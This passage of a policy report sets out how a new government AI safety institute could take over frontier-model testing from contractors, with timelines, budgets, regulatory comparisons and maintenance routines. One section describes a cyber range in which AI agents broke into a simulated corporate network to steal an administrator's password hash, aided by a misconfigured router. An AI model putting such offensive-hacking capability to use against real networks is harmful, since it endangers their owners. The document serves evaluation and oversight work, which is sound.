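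In the last check, the team has to report by a fixed deadline. The organiser gives the team as much time as it would expect to have before a real release. To make the exercise realistic, the organiser might suspend the team's account for a day, or replace the model with a slightly different version halfway through to see whether the team notices.

The team can pass without finishing everything. After the o1 test, AISI acknowledged that it hadn't had time to establish the limits of the model's hacking ability, and a new institute should be equally frank about what it hasn't tested. It should fail if its report looks complete but doesn't disclose that some tasks had three attempts instead of ten. After the deadline, the reviewers should rerun part of the test, taking as long as they need. If their conclusion differs from the team's, they need to find out whether the team lacked time or overlooked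 something in the transcripts it already had.

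## How long the transfer takes and what it costs

None of the five stages has a fixed length, and no government is known to have completed them all. The best available evidence is how long existing institutes took to get from a decision to a first test result. A full transfer should take longer, because an institute can publish a result before anyone has compared its work with a more experienced team's.

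### From decision to first result

| | Britain | European Union | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | June 2023: the taskforce's chair arrives | August 2024: the AI Act enters into force | November 2025: the government announces an institute |
| Organisation in place | November 2023: the taskforce becomes an institute | January 2026: at least one contractor starts work | April 2026: planned start |
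| First testing | By February 2024, on unreleased models | July 2025, in a joint exercise | Within a month of starting, with partners |
| First published result of its own | May 2024, on public models | None known | None known |

Britain moved fastest. Its team had begun testing models before release within about eight months of Ian Hogarth's arrival as chair, according to a list of past announcements from the AI Security Institute. The institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, published its first results on 20 May 2024, 11 months after his arrival, from tests it had run that April on publicly available models. It mentioned an earlier test of an unreleased model but gave no findings. It did not publish detailed results for a named model it had tested before release until November 2024, 17 months after Hogarth's arrival. Those results came from joint tests with the American institute.

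These dates show how quickly a well-funded team can start testing, but not how quickly it can work without outside help, because AISI relied on partners from the start and was still buying large evaluation contracts in 2025.

In the EU, the Commission's power to evaluate models took effect in August 2026, two years after the AI Act entered into force, but the AI Office was still learning how to use it. Its contractors had started work only about seven months earlier and are due to continue until around the end of 2028, so the Office may depend on them for more than two years after gaining this power.

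Australia planned to have in-house testing of frontier models working about five months after announcing its AI safety institute. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), a set of internal papers released under freedom of information law, shows that officials expected to make the announcement on 25 November 2025 and have the testing working by 30 April 2026. They planned to set up a project board in the first week and start bringing in technical staff and computing in December. They listed recruitment, computer procurement and security among the possible causes of delay, and expected slow progress over the summer holidays.

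Australia's AI Safety Institute seems to have started roughly on time. In *AI Safety Forum*, a speech he gave in Sydney as assistant minister for technology, Charlton said the institute was testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month of operations. But "with technical partners" could mean anything from sharing the work equally to watching someone else do it. The industry minister, Ayres, promised technical assessments and published research when he announced the institute. Its web page describes joint exercises to which Australia has contributed, but no evaluation that the institute ran alone. It may have given results to ministers privately.

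Less is known about the smaller institutes. Japan launched its institute in February 2024 and was helping to lead the International Network's exercise on agents by July 2025. South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 and published the data-leakage tests with Singapore in 2026. Singapore saved time by giving the role to an existing university centre in May 2024. All three produced joint results within about two years of starting, a reasonable target for a small institute that already has partners.

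### A schedule for taking over one test

The schedule below is for an institute that starts with no evaluators and takes over one type of test, such as cyberattack tests. The durations are the author's estimates, in months.

| Step | Fast | Slow | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire the first evaluators and sign the contract | 6 | 9 | Procurement; the EU needed at least eight months from tender to first meeting |
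| Observe | 2 | 4 | When the contractor next runs the test |
| Run parts | 4 | 6 | Secure computing and the containment drill |
| Parallel run on two models | 4 | 8 | Model releases and access |
| Lead two tests with outside review | 4 | 8 | Model releases, access and the reviewers' time |
| Total | 20 | 35 | |

Almost half of the total time depends on how often the institute can get a suitable model. The last two steps need four complete tests, which take eight months in all if each test takes two months, including the wait for a model and the comparison of results, or 16 months if each takes four. Institutes can shorten the wait by using newly released models for the parallel runs, as long as they also practise with an unreleased one before testing alone.

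The schedule includes no time for repeating failed work. An institute that had to repeat a parallel run on two models would need another four to eight months. Biological tests would probably take longer than cyber tests because the experts are scarcer. An institute can work on several types of test at once only if it has enough experienced people to supervise them.

A minister who announces an institute can reasonably expect it to publish a test of a public model within a year, as Britain's did. Testing unreleased models independently in that time would require skipping most of the checks.

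### What existing institutes spend

The budgets in this table cover different kinds of work, so the totals are only roughly comparable.

| Body | Budget | Technical staff | What the money covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | £66m in 2025/26; £60m a year planned from 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Over 100 (November 2025) | Testing, research and support for outside researchers |
| United States | $10m a year (mid-2025) | Not known | The whole centre |
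| Proposed larger US centre | $155m to $275m to set up, then $67m to $155m a year | 80 to 150 | Testing, research, emergency warnings and secure computing |
| Australia | A$29.8m over four years from 2025-26, then A$7.9m a year | Not known | Four teams, one of which tests models |
| Canada | C$50m over five years | Not known | The whole institute |

The British staff figure comes from EIN Presswire's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government’s AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025), a release from a campaign group, and matches AISI's own later count. The budget figures come from the ministry, DSIT (2025), which describes the £60 million a year as enough to maintain current operations. That is 9% less than the 2025/26 budget, and because the amount stays flat until 2030, inflation will reduce its value further.

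HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million for AISI that October, without saying how many years it would cover. If spread evenly over the three years to March 2030, it would raise AISI's budget to £100 million a year. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists a separate £40 million for a new unit to investigate incidents involving rogue agents. A smaller country might give that work to its institute.

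Australia will spend far less. Dudley-Nicholson reports in *AI on a budget* that the institute had A$3.5 million for its first financial year, which leaves an average of about A$8.8 million for each of the next three. Independent senator David Pocock asked why it had so much less than its British and Canadian counterparts. Ayres replied that the institute's capability would grow over time.

The comparison with Britain is a little unfair to Australia, whose institute can draw on the Australian Signals Directorate and on CSIRO, the national science agency, which have their own budgets. But only one of the institute's four teams does hands-on testing. The others track emerging risks, advise government agencies and deal with regulators. The government also set this budget before it proposed an AI safety regulator, so the same money will have to cover more work if the institute has to support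 that regulator as well as ministers.

AISI's 2025/26 budget divided by 100 technical staff is £660,000 per person, or about $880,000 at $1.34 to the pound. The true figure is somewhat lower because AISI had more than 100 technical staff, but it is still several times the top technical salary of £145,000. A government that budgets only for salaries won't have the money to run evaluations.

### The estimate for a larger American centre

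*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a Federation of American Scientists memo proposing a much bigger version of CAISI, gives the most detailed public estimate of what a large institute would cost. Its lowest staff and budget figures work out to about $840,000 a year per technical employee, and its highest to about $1.03 million. AISI's actual spending per technical employee falls within that range, so the proposed running costs look plausible.

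The set-up cost of $155 million to $275 million is harder to apply elsewhere because the proposed centre would do more than test models. Its director would send threat assessments directly to the president and could call emergency meetings of national security officials. The centre would also have a computing facility disconnected from outside networks and secure enough to resist the most capable foreign governments. It would need this facility to hold copies of developers' model weights and to run tests that use secret material such as nuclear weapons designs.

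The computers would probably account for little of the set-up cost. The memo cites an estimate that a testing cluster would need 128 to 512 advanced chips. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, 512 chips would cost about $20 million. Most of the rest would presumably go on securing the computers. The memo cites researchers who believe no existing data centre or AI laboratory is secure enough, so part of the money would pay for inventing new protections.

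The Federation of American Scientists proposed four phases for CAISI. In the first six months, the centre would borrow classified computing from the Department of Energy's laboratories and start procuring the secure facility. In the next six months, it would obtain special hiring powers. Construction would begin between months 12 and 18, while the centre recruited its 80 to 150 technical staff. It would reach full capacity some time after that. CAISI already existed and had experience of testing models, so a country starting with nothing would need longer.

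The memo's target was full capacity by early 2027, but the real centre still had no permanent leader in November 2026. The estimate is therefore untested, and large government building projects often cost more than planned. A smaller country can still copy the idea of borrowing a classified facility before deciding whether to build one.

### A three-year budget for 30 staff

The following budget is for a new institute that takes over two types of test from contractors. It uses British prices because Britain has published the most figures. The institute doesn't hold developers' weights, and it borrows a classified room from another agency when it needs one.

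| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 20, averaging £105,000 | Midpoint of AISI's salary range; number assumed |
| Other staff | 10, averaging £55,000 | Assumption |
| Pensions and employer's tax | One-third of salary | Assumption, guided by AISI's pension rate |
| Average staff in post | 12, 24 and 30 in the three years | Assumption |
| Travel, equipment and vetting | £15,000 per person a year | Assumption |
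| Model usage | £150,000 per model tested | 600 runs at the $168 median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, doubled for tuning and repeats; run numbers assumed |
| Models tested | 2, 6 and 8 in the three years | Assumption |
| Rented chips | 32 at $6 an hour, from the middle of year 1 | Assumption, including a premium for security |
| Secure rooms and networks | £2m, once | Assumption |
| Live monitoring of agents | £450,000 a year from year 2 | Assumption |
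| Contracts | Two at £950,000 a year, plus £500,000 a year for training and handover | DSIT's 2024 offer for chemical and biological work; the rest assumed |

These inputs give the following totals, in millions of pounds.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 1.6 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.8 |
| Model usage | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Secure computing | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 6.0 |
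| Contracts | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 7.2 |
| Total | 6.9 | 8.2 | 9.3 | 24.4 |

Staff are the largest item but make up only 36% of the total. At about two Australian dollars to the pound, the average of £8.1 million a year is nearly twice what Australia plans to spend on its institute once it is fully running. But if the institute matched the British level of £660,000 for each of its 20 technical staff, it would spend £13.2 million in year 3 instead of £9.3 million. AISI does research and supports outside researchers, which this institute would not, but the difference may also mean that the assumptions are too low.

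The next table changes one input at a time, to show which matters most.

| Input | Range tried | Three-year total |
|---|---|---|
| Average technical salary | £65,000 to £145,000 | £22.0m to £26.7m |
| Usage per model | £5,000 to £380,000 | £22.1m to £28.1m |
| Contracts | One package at the same rate, or two at £5m each over three years | £20.8m to £27.2m |
| Facility for developers' weights | None, or half the lower US set-up estimate | £24.4m to about £82m |

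Holding developers' weights adds far more to the total cost than anything else. Even half of the lowest American set-up cost would more than triple the budget. A new institute should therefore have a specific test in mind before it commits to a facility for holding weights.

Among the ordinary costs, contracts and model usage matter more than pay. Recruiting all technical staff at the top of AISI's pay range would add only £2.3 million over three years, so leaving the experienced evaluator's post empty would be a false economy. Usage is the hardest cost to predict. The lower figure is based on tasks capped at 2.5 million tokens, and the higher one on long runs at GPT-6 Astra's cost of $429 each. Newer models may be cheaper to run, but evaluators may use the savings to run longer tests. The budget should let the institute move money between usage and other items during the year.

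Developers sometimes offer free usage. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in credits to Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, a separate body from AISI. An evaluator that accepted credits could avoid most of its usage bill, but a developer could then limit testing by letting the credits run out. The evaluator would be safer using credits for training and development and paying for its most important tests.

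A transfer is unlikely to save money. If the government kept buying the two tests and employed only five people to read the results critically, it would spend about £10 million over three years, assuming the same model usage and the same contracts without the handover terms. Building the institute adds about £14 million to that. After the handover, the institute would still cost £6.9 million a year without any contracts, compared with about £3.8 million a year for continuing to buy the tests. This comparison is incomplete because a 30-person institute can do more than run two tests, but the government would have to justify the extra cost by what it gains in independence and security.

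### Longer records from nuclear and medicines regulation

Governments have built technical regulators with foreign help before. Since 2007, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has guided countries new to nuclear power through its *Milestones* approach. In three phases, a country studies whether to build a plant, prepares to invite bids, and gets ready to operate the plant. The IAEA expects the process to take 10 to 15 years. Creating a competent regulator is only part of it, but the regulator has to be ready before each major decision.

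The United Arab Emirates took about that long. It published its nuclear policy in April 2008 and created its regulator, the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation, in September 2009. The regulator licensed construction of the first two reactors at the Barakah plant in July 2012, less than three years after its creation. It issued the first operating licence in February 2020, more than ten years after its creation.

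The UAE's nuclear regulator bought in much of its early expertise. Its first director general, William Travers, had been a senior official at the American nuclear regulator. Outside consultancies helped it review the construction application, and it could draw on the South Korean regulator's work on the same reactor design. Travers's successor, Christer Viktorsson, had also spent his earlier career abroad and was still in charge when the regulator issued the operating licence. For a decade, the regulator made its own decisions while foreign specialists held some of its most important posts.

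Older nuclear regulators also use outside experts, often from a technical support organisation, which analyses safety for the regulator but does not make its decisions. France kept its regulator and its technical institute separate for more than 20 years before merging them in January 2025. Under the IAEA's safety standards, a regulator may take outside advice but remains responsible for the decision. By the same standard, an AI institute could keep a contractor for difficult parts of a test and still have completed its transfer, if its own staff could judge the contractor's work and answer for the conclusion.

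Medicines agencies provide more cases. The World Health Organization (WHO) rates them on four maturity levels. An agency at level 1 has some elements of a regulatory system, and one at level 2 performs some of the essential functions. An agency at level 3 has a stable system that works well as a whole, and at level 4 its performance is also advanced and continuously improving.

| Country | Agency created | Reached level 3 | Years |
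|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 1993 | 2022 | 29 |
| Tanzania | 2003 | 2018 | 15 |
| Rwanda | 2018 | 2024 | 6 |

The table probably overstates how long Nigeria and Tanzania needed. WHO developed its present rating tool only in the 2010s, so either agency may have reached the standard before anyone measured it. Rwanda started later, with a clear target and other countries' experience to learn from. A new AI institute can similarly use free software and published methods that weren't available to Britain in 2023.

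Mature medicines agencies still rely on one another. Under a WHO procedure, national agencies can read WHO's full assessment of a medicine and aim to decide on it within 90 days, instead of repeating the whole review. Singapore's agency, which in 2022 became the first to reach level 4, still offers shorter reviews for medicines that trusted foreign agencies have approved. Reliance works for medicines because an agency can see the evidence behind another's decision, so a government that receives only the score from a foreign AI test has a weaker basis for relying on it.

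The comparison fails mainly because AI tests go out of date so quickly. Barakah has four reactors of the same design, each meant to run for about 60 years, so what the regulator learned from the first helped it license the other three. A medicine's ingredients also stay the same after approval, but AI developers replace their models within months. In the year AISI published Zero Energy, two models beat it in every completed run. If a test stays useful for 12 months and the takeover takes 30, the test the contractor delivers at the start will be out of date well before the institute can run it alone. The institute has to learn how to build the next test, so it should be writing some of the new tasks itself by the parallel run.

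AI also has no equivalent of the IAEA's review missions or WHO's ratings. The International Network doesn't certify that an institute is competent, so each institute has to arrange its own outside review, and ministers have no common scale for judging its competence.

Nuclear regulators can also make applicants wait. The operator of Barakah applied for its first operating licence in 2015 and received it almost five years later, partly because the operator itself needed more time to prepare. It could not start a reactor until the regulator was satisfied. Most AI institutes cannot delay a release, so if their staff aren't ready when a model arrives, the developer can release it without their evaluation.

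## Keeping the capacity after the handover

An institute that passes its readiness checks can lose the ability to test models on its own within a year or two, without anyone intending it. Models improve until they pass every task, or the only people who understand a test take other jobs. A new minister may want the staff for something else. An institute that has done well may also stop paying the outside reviewer who found its mistakes. Ministers would soon notice a loss of access to models, because testing would stop. These other losses are harder to spot, because the institute can still produce scores.

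### When tests become too easy

Once the best models pass nearly all of a test, it can no longer show whether the next model is more dangerous than the last. By then, models have also exceeded the level of ability the test was meant to warn about.

Hacking tests have become outdated quickly. Models' success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. No model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025, but Anthropic's Mythos Preview later completed them 73% of the time.

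AISI has had to change the kind of test it runs as well as the difficulty. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes its move from adapting public hacking challenges to building its own cyber ranges. The public challenges were too simple and unrealistic, and they represented defenders' monitoring poorly. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, an AISI range that simulates a small, weakly defended network. AISI has since built a series of harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and Zero Energy is the hardest so far.

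### The Zero Energy range

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with SpecterOps and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

The network's corporate, management and research divisions each have a separate system for managing accounts. Its defences include single sign-on, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and a dedicated workstation for administrators. The model starts on a machine running Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools. To succeed, it has to recover the password hash of the research domain's main administrator. A hash is a scrambled form of a password that an attacker can sometimes use directly to log in. AISI gave the models this objective and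 no hints.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, told The Guardian.

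The two Astra models treated the task as research, forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges, according to Help Net Security.

AISI gave many caveats about the results besides the disabled safeguards and the lack of human defenders to back up the network's automated protection. It switched off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login details, because it didn't work well in the simulation. The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or old, neglected systems. These differences don't necessarily make it easier to attack than a real network, since neglected systems often give attackers a way in.

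The most important caveat is that the misconfigured router let the models disguise their connections as internal traffic. They could then reach protected services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines, although they still had no login credentials. The results are therefore much better evidence of what the models can do once inside a network than of whether they could get in. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version.

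Other limitations probably made the models look weaker than they are. A better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent might have improved the results. The Jakarta Post reports that AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

GPT-5.6 Sol probably had the same head start, in which case the router fault doesn't explain the difference between the models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also suggests a real improvement. On a separate set of challenges, GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several previously unknown vulnerabilities that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. Irregular has worked for both AISI and OpenAI, so its evaluation isn't fully independent, but its tests did not depend on AISI's router.

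### Replacing a test before it expires

An institute that waits for a model to beat its hardest test before building the next one will have no suitable test in the meantime. The pass rate on Zero Energy gave no warning, going from zero for GPT-5.6 Sol, a July model, to 100% for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. An institute can get earlier warning by recording partial progress, such as whether the model gained its first login or took over one of the three divisions.

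A range with no planted route also has no known solution that the institute can run to check that the range is solvable. If every model fails, the reason may be that there is no way in. Paying human specialists to attack the range first would help, but if they failed too, the institute still wouldn't know whether a route exists.

The institute also has to estimate how hard the next test should be. AISI measures models' hacking ability by how long the tasks they can complete would take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months for tasks completed with 80% reliability, and newer models have since exceeded that trend.

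Suppose an institute needs five months to build a test and wants it to last another 12. It has to aim 17 months ahead:

- doubling every 8 months: 2^(17/8) ≈ 4.4 times today's task length
- doubling every 4.7 months: 2^(17/4.7) ≈ 12 times today's task length

If the institute plans for the slower rate and progress follows the faster one, models will catch up with the test about five months after it is finished. The calculation is rough, because task length is an imperfect measure of difficulty and AISI's estimate assumes a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. But it suggests the institute should start building the next test as soon as the current one is in use.

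An expired test still has uses. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy every time, but the newer one took little more than a third as long and cost about 40% as much, so the range can still show improvement. AISI has used The Last Ones to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Peter Haigh of the NCSC expects open models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027, and an institute that maintains a range like Zero Energy could tell its government when that happens.

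### Why contractors remain useful

AISI still needed a contractor three years after its creation, because building a realistic company network takes skills that an evaluation team may use only once or twice a year. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* quotes AISI thanking the firm for designing and building its earlier ranges too. SpecterOps also offers dozens of ready-made scenarios and can host them. A small institute could use these for training or to fill a gap quickly, but they are a poor substitute for private tests because other customers may have used them.

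Contractors' interests can change after an institute hires them. SpecterOps (2026) announced on 5 November that it had joined OpenAI's partner network and would help customers use OpenAI's cyber models. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy from 10 to 13 November, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. There is no evidence that the partnership affected the test, but a firm that sells services using a developer's models may benefit when those models do well. An institute whose contractor has such an interest should have someone else check the range the contractor built.

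That check should cover the finished network as well as the plans. The NCSC's review of Zero Energy's design found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI, which cites another outlet. AISI's own review missed the router fault. A design review can't reveal a misconfigured router, but an outside specialist who spent a few days trying to reach the protected services might have noticed it.

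### What survived in the United States

On the first day of the Trump administration, in January 2025, the White House personnel office issued a memo suggesting that federal agencies consider firing probationary employees, who included new hires, people who had moved between agencies and some new managers. Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* says that virtually all the institute's staff were on probation, so the memo could have ended its work. That did not happen, and the administration later clarified that it wasn't directing agencies to fire probationary staff.

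Any new institute that hires most of its team at once has a similar weakness. At the EU AI Office, for example, everyone who takes one of the six-year contract posts planned for 2027 and stays for the full term would have to leave in 2033. Spreading recruitment over several years would reduce the risk.

The American institute kept its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI when it was reorganised as CAISI in June 2025. It has since added three more.

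The centre's headcount isn't public, so it is harder to tell how many of the original staff stayed, but its leadership has certainly been unstable. Some of its methods probably survived, since it was still testing models with AISI in July 2026. By November 2026, however, it had stopped publishing its research. American officials may still receive the results, but other governments can't learn from them.

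One view is that the reorganisation weakened safety work. The new mandate focuses on national security, while the 2024 tests also covered models' ability to do AI research. A centre told to resist foreign regulation of American technology also has less reason to publicise faults in American models, because foreign regulators could use the evidence.

The opposing view is that a narrower mandate focused testing on dangers that governments of either party would want to understand. Hyperdimensional made a related argument before the reorganisation. It blamed the Biden administration for making "AI safety" divisive by using the term for everything from biased algorithms to catastrophe. The institute's staff were drawn into the dispute even though they worked mainly on catastrophic risks. But Hyperdimensional also called for more funding for the institute and, eventually, for tests that would help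 users such as hospitals choose an AI system.

For national security, the continuing agreements and evaluations support the second view. They don't answer the objection that other risks now get less attention. The end of publication is weak evidence for either side, because it came more than a year after the new mandate and followed repeated changes of leadership.

Political support can also take evaluators away from testing. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says AISI is helping to decide how the government should respond to incidents involving AI agents, as well as evaluating the latest models. Both jobs need people who understand how agents behave. An institute could protect its testing by agreeing with ministers on a minimum number of evaluators who cannot be moved to other work without a written decision.

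### A maintenance routine

The routine below is a proposal. Its effort figures are the author's estimates, in person-months per year for each type of test, such as cyber or biology.

| Measure | What it prevents | Institute staff | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve of harder tests | A gap when models beat the current test | 10 | 10 |
| Two people able to run each test | Losing a test when one person leaves | 2 | 0 |
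| Yearly outside replication | Mistakes and weak elicitation that nobody inside notices | 1 | 3 |
| Standby contract | A missed release when staff leave or several models arrive together | 1 | 1 |
| Published methods | Losing the knowledge in a reorganisation | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 15 | 14 |

At the institute budgeted earlier, with 20 technical staff and two types of test, the routine would occupy the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, or an eighth of the technical team. Outside work would cost about £560,000 a year if a specialist cost £20,000 a month, adding about 8% to the £6.9 million annual cost of running the institute without contractors.

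The reserve is by far the largest expense. The institute should try out the reserve only on open-weight models until the reserve is needed. Each new range needs its own containment check, because AISI's July 2026 incident happened during an exercise comparing a new range with an existing one.

Training a second person to run each test makes an institute much less likely to lose the ability to run it. Suppose an institute runs four tests and each evaluator has a one-in-four chance of leaving during the year. If a different person runs each test, there is a 68% chance that at least one test will have nobody left to run it. With two people per test, each covering only that test, the chance falls to 23%. The risk is higher if colleagues leave together. The second person should run the whole test at least once every six months, because reading the instructions is not enough practice.

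For the yearly replication, an outside team should choose a recent evaluation, repeat part of it with its own prompts and tools, and read a sample of the original transcripts. Most of the cost is staff time. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median price, 12 runs of Zero Energy would cost only about $2,000. Two institutes could replicate each other's evaluations without a fee, but each should bring in a different reviewer every few years, since long-term partners may come to share blind spots.

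A standby contract commits a firm to supplying evaluators within an agreed time, perhaps two weeks. The firm should run one test each year as a rehearsal, which would reveal expired security clearances and broken accounts. The institute also needs a limit on how often it can use the contract. Otherwise it may leave posts empty and gradually come to depend on the firm again.

The institute can usually publish its software, scoring rules, statistical methods and known faults without much risk. AISI's account of Zero Energy, for example, describes the router fault so readers can judge the result. The institute should withhold private tasks, working attack routes and anything that draws on secret information. To protect this unpublished material, it could leave an encrypted copy with another government agency and have someone check once a year that the copy still opens and runs.

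An institute with five evaluators couldn't do all of this. It should start with the second trained person and the outside replication, which together take three person-months of its own staff's time for each type of test. It could share the work on harder tests with a partner, although a leak or a fault in those tests would then affect both countries.
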